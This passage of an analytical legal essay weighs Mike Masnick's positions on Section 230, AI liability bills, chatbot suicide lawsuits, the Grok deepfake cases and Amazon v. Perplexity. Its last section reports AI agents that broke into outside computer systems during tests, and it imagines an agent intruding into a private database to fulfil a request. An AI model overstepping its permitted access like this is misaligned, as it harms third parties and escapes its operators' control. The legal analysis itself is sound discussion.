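When the bill first appeared, Masnick asked in Techdirt why the senators needed to write it if Section 230 did not cover AI companies. He suggested that they must agree with Miers more than with Wyden and Cox, who had said that Section 230 did not protect AI output. In December he wrote more directly that if Wyden and Cox were right, the bill "isn't even needed".

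This is one of his weaker arguments. Legislatures often pass laws to settle a point that lawyers dispute, and the sponsors said they wanted to "clarify" this one. Proskauer's lawyers set out respectable arguments on both sides at the time, and more than three years later no appeals court seems to have decided the question. Congress passed Section 230 itself without waiting for higher courts to decide whether the Prodigy ruling was correct.

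A clear rule would also reduce the litigation costs that worry Masnick, even if it went against AI companies. He could fairly answer that this bill was redundant for AI output and harmful for everything else. But his objection would then be to the exception's breadth, and the senators could have limited it to unlawful material that a service's own AI had created.

### Cruz's objection in December 2023

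Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Masnick heard rumours of the plan early in December and published his warning. TechFreedom and twelve other organisations then wrote to the Senate's two party leaders in a letter that the R Street Institute published as *S. 1993 Coalition Letter December 11 2023*. The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. On 12 December Masnick wrote that the bill's opponents needed only one senator to object, though he had heard that no Democrat was interested.

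Hawley made his request on the morning of 13 December. He told the Senate that technology companies enjoyed a government subsidy, that a chatbot user had killed himself, and that parents should be able to sue these companies like any others. Masnick disputed all of this, including the idea that the chatbot's company should be held responsible for the suicide. An objection from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was enough to stop the bill.

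Masnick was surprised that Ted Cruz stopped the bill, because he blames Cruz for many of the myths about Section 230. In Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, he agreed with Cruz that the Senate should not rush through a bill that had received no committee review or testimony, and that repealing Section 230 would lead to more censorship. He was lukewarm about Cruz's argument that the United States had to stay ahead of China, which Cruz supported with a figure of $38 billion invested in American AI startups that year.

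Masnick rejected Cruz's plan for the law, which would take protection away from large companies that "censor" users. He thinks forcing websites to carry speech they do not want would be unconstitutional. The two men therefore opposed the bill for largely different reasons, and Cruz told Hawley he agreed that Section 230 was too broad. Cruz's objection is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted. Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), lists nothing after that objection, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

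### Later proposals in Congress

Hawley next introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when a defective one harms them. Hawley compared such a system to a defective toy car, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*.

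That December, members of both parties proposed to end Section 230. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill with a single operative sentence, under which the law would have "no force or effect after December 31, 2026" (U.S. House of Representatives' *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025)). She said that technology companies were silencing people for their views, a complaint unrelated to AI, and that Congress would reform the law only if a deadline forced it to (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025)). She wanted companies to be protected for removing unlawful material, but not for removing whatever they found "otherwise objectionable".

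Masnick answered the next day in Techdirt that "it's a repeal", whatever Hageman called it. He argued that without Section 230, a host could spend up to $5 million to win a suit that it can now end for about $100,000. Judging by Engine's estimates, the higher figure looks like the cost of an expensive case rather than a typical one. He is right that Section 230 would end if Congress missed the deadline, and Congress often fails to agree on a replacement for a law that many members dislike. If Masnick and Cruz are right that repeal would lead hosts to delete more, it would also be an odd remedy for Hageman's complaint.

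In the same week, Durbin and the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham introduced a Senate bill to repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* lists Hawley and Blumenthal, who had once wanted an exception for AI, as sponsors.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combined the two approaches in her proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she outlined in December 2025. The bill would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and deny Section 230 protection to "Bad Samaritan" platforms that facilitate or solicit content that breaks federal criminal law. In Techdirt's *Marsha Blackburn Bundles Every Bad Tech Bill Into One*, Masnick called the duty of care "basically an anti-230". He predicted that people would sue whenever something bad happened and someone involved had used an AI tool, until only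 a few giant companies could afford to offer AI.

He also argued that the "Bad Samaritan" rule was partly redundant, because Section 230 already exempts federal criminal law. A reader pointed out in the comments that the existing exemption allows prosecutions, whereas Blackburn wanted to allow civil suits, and only against platforms that acted "purposefully". This correction does not affect Masnick's other point, that a platform accused of facilitating a crime would have to argue about its purpose, which judges can rarely settle at the first stage of a case.

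Blackburn went further in March 2026 with a full draft that would end Section 230 completely and let federal and state attorneys general, as well as private plaintiffs, sue AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft incorporated Graham's bill, so the repeal would take effect after two years (Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

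None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by the start of January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what kind of AI legislation would follow. Section 230 remains under threat despite the change of control, since five of the ten senators who introduced the repeal bill are Democrats.

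## Deaths, sexual deepfakes and AI agents: whom he would hold responsible

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The Daily Journal reported that in the last seven months of his life, he went from using ChatGPT for homework to discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and their lawyer called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

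Masnick wrote about *Raine v. OpenAI* on Techdirt the following month. He found the transcripts horrifying but opposed holding OpenAI liable. He based his argument on personal agency, First Amendment cases about books, and what companies do when they fear lawsuits. He did not rely on Section 230, which would be hard to apply to ChatGPT's own words.

### Blame for a suicide

Masnick thinks the decision to die by suicide belongs to the person who makes it. He points out that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that Adam get help, and that Adam found ways to change the context. He also warns that people considering suicide could use the law to take revenge. A school friend of his died, apparently after a relationship ended, and Masnick asks whether the former partner, who was already traumatised, should also have faced a lawsuit.

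He had made the same argument in his 2023 reply to Hawley on Techdirt, adding that nobody could know whether a chatbot had made the difference for the man in Hawley's example, and that liability would leave troubled teenagers with even fewer places to turn. His doubt about causation was reasonable when the public knew so little about the case. Adam's parents have months of transcripts, which give a court much more to examine, though they can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

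US courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's suicide, except when a hospital or jail had the person in its care. OpenAI's defence also resembles Masnick's argument. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company told the court the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions.

But Masnick goes too far when he writes that blaming a third party suggests the person who died "had no agency at all". One reader commented that people can have agency and still be open to influence, especially when they are vulnerable. California law already allows for this, since a jury can divide responsibility between an injured person and the maker of a defective product. The comparison with the former partner is also weak, because ending a relationship is not a wrong, and a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people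 can test how it responds to a suicidal teenager and change it.

### Books and chatbots

Masnick's First Amendment argument rests on two cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable. In *Smith v. Linn*, a Pennsylvania court protected the publisher of a diet book after a reader followed the diet and died. Masnick says that if these cases had gone the other way, lawyers would respond to any death by looking for a book, video or Wikipedia page to blame.

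That is a good reason not to punish a chatbot company merely because its product repeated facts that anyone can find in a library, but the Raines' claim is different. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, describes their theory as strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. On their theory, ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

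*Winter* supports both sides here. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

A book also gives every reader the same text and can't react to any of them. Masnick argues that ChatGPT "doesn't know the context" and just tries to help with whatever a user asks. But in his own account, ChatGPT had already responded to Adam's suicidal thoughts and urged him to tell someone, so the relevant context was in the conversations. In another of the suits, a 23-year-old told ChatGPT that he was about to end his life, and it answered with an affectionate farewell. Unlike an author, who can't know that a particular reader is in danger, a company can design a chatbot to change its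 behaviour when a user says so.

The leading ruling on this question came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech. According to the National Law Review, the federal court in Florida ruled that the company could assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. It let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

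This is a sensible line, but chatbots make it hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. A tendency to agree with a despairing user is one too, but it shows up only in the chatbot's words. Higher courts may also decide that chatbot output is speech, since people read it for information and ideas, much as they read a book. That won't happen in *Garcia*, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

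Section 230 has played a small part in these cases. OpenAI's response in *Raine* reportedly listed it among the company's defences, but no court appears to have ruled on it in a suit over a death linked to a chatbot. The National Law Review describes it only as an argument that AI companies "may" make. Apart from the authorship problem, the defence may not apply to a claim about a product's design, which does not necessarily treat the company as a publisher. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap on this basis over a feature that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech will also find it awkward to argue that someone else supplied them. Character Technologies partly avoided this conflict by relying on its users' right to listen.

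In the California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with similar suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. There were 12 cases at first, and five of the eight described in the motion for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). By December 2026 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and no reports of a verdict in any of them.

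Judge Seeborg, who decided *Bouck*, also refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while a related state case went ahead (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He did not rule on whether the company was to blame. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and many of their allegations echoed earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

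### Liability and surveillance

Masnick's main practical argument is that liability leads companies to spy on their users. After the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would send the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others to human reviewers, who could ban them or report an imminent threat to the police. Masnick doubts these reviewers would know when calling the police would make things worse, since an encounter with armed officers can be fatal for someone in a crisis. He would rather see more spending on mental health care and less stigma around asking for help.

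Masnick's worry is reasonable, but his example does not fit *Raine* very well. The policy he quotes covers threats to other people, and OpenAI said in the same statement that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. He also acknowledges that OpenAI improved its safety protocols, so the pressure on the company may have produced both the monitoring he fears and the safer design the plaintiffs want.

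How much surveillance follows probably depends on what courts require. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts imposed such a duty, OpenAI would have to search conversations for dangerous users, and Masnick's prediction would very likely come true.

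A duty to design the chatbot more safely is different, because the software already processes each message to answer it. A company can make it refuse certain help to a user who has mentioned suicide without having an employee read the conversation. But a cautious company might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with a novelist, or with someone worried about a friend. Masnick writes that companies facing lawsuits "develop more ways to shift risk and monitor users", but product liability also gives them a reason to make the product safer, which should reduce injuries and claims. There is too little evidence about chatbots to say which effect would be larger.

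### Grok and the user who asks for an illegal image

The user's guilt is much clearer in the Grok cases. Around the end of 2025, it emerged that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexual images from photographs of her, some taken when she was a child, and that the company failed to remove the generated images when she asked (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)).

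In July xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He had been arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and said he had written misleading prompts to get around its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. This is apparently the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced (The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

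xAI relies on an indemnification clause in its terms of service, under which users agree to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of Grok. It wants Harwood to pay if his victims sue. Masnick, writing a week later in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, saw no sign that any of them had sued xAI. He also noticed that the company's argument would apply to any breach of its terms, whether or not the user had committed a crime.

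Masnick says the suit feels "very wrong", although he writes in the same article that he has "long argued" that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for their violations. A reader called the suit "the logical conclusion of that stance". Masnick thinks Musk promoted this use of Grok by asking it for a picture of himself in a bikini and calling the result "perfect". He also faults xAI for failing to lock Grok down, for making abuse "trivially easy to produce at scale", and for leaving its own part out of the complaint. He considers what Harwood allegedly did monstrous and wants real justice for the victims, but he does not say whether people suing xAI should win.

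Under Masnick's principles, plaintiffs could win against xAI. In his reply to Hawley, he wrote that an intermediary is still liable for anything it does itself to make speech illegal. The photographs that users uploaded were often innocent, and Grok added the sexual content, so xAI could lose its Section 230 protection under the material contribution test, even though users asked for the change. Promoting the illegal use would weaken xAI's position further.

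It is hard to hold this against xAI and ignore similar choices by OpenAI. Masnick could answer that encouraging abuse differs from failing to prevent a tragedy, and that distinction is fair when applied to Musk's behaviour. But it doesn't cover Masnick's complaint about weak safeguards, which is close to the Raines' argument.

Suing the user may not help the victims much either. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. According to her lawsuit, xAI did not respond when the police asked for the images and for IP address information that would have helped identify him. If this is true, victims left to pursue the user would depend on help that xAI did not give in this case.

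Indemnification also differs from Section 230 immunity in who bears the loss when the user cannot pay. If a court ordered xAI to compensate a victim, the victim could collect from xAI even if Harwood could not repay the company. Under Section 230, the victim would bear that loss. Someone who thinks the user is the main wrongdoer can therefore still prefer indemnification, provided that companies use it only against people who deliberately break the law.

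### AI agents that act on their own

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, raise the same issue about actions. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity let users keep using it there and got around Amazon's block by not identifying the software. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)).

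The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this to mean a person rather than software. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions to the assistant, but the requests to Amazon came from the user's own browser, so the court concluded that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). It reached the same result under a broader California law, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

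Although the case does not involve Section 230, it fits Masnick's view that a tool's maker is not responsible for what a user does with it. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, praised the ruling on similar grounds. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, Masnick welcomed the ruling mainly because it weakens an earlier decision against Power Ventures, a company that let people view several social networks in one place. The same court had held that Power Ventures broke the hacking law by accessing Facebook, even though users had authorised it to use their accounts. Masnick thinks that decision helped the largest platforms lock up their users' data.

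He also sees a danger in the new ruling. If users are the ones accessing a site, a company that dislikes agents can threaten those users, and a lawyer's letter can frighten people even if no lawsuit follows. In his view, the court has shifted liability rather than removed it. The judges also worried about users, noting that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

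The ruling is also narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for its assistant's actions, or whether Perplexity would count as entering a site if it had more control over the assistant.

Masnick's approach is harder to apply when no person chose the act. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems during tests. Masnick says the agents were following the companies' instructions to achieve a goal by any means necessary, but no employee had decided to break into anything. There was no outside user to blame either. Under his principle, the companies would therefore seem to be responsible, since they built the agents, set the goals and ran the tests.

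Masnick compares these incidents with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction under the CFAA. Robert Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, though not to do as much damage as it did. The AI companies, by contrast, had tried to keep their agents inside a test environment, and Masnick thinks charges are unlikely because of this difference in intent. But he warns OpenAI and Anthropic not to take comfort from the Perplexity ruling, because a company could still be liable for how it configures an agent, and he adds that other laws may apply.

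Negligence is the obvious legal claim, since a plaintiff would need to show only that the company was careless and that this caused harm, not that anyone intended a break-in. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), several nonprofits rely instead on unfair competition law. They cite incidents in which agents acted without human intervention, and ask a California court for orders against five AI companies.

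The cases between Perplexity's and the test incidents may be the hardest. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a document, and it breaks into a private database to get it. The user asked only for the document, and the company that supplied the agent did not choose the target. If liability requires a person who intended the intrusion, there may be nobody to hold liable. *Walters* raised the same problem, since Riehl had not asked ChatGPT for a lie.
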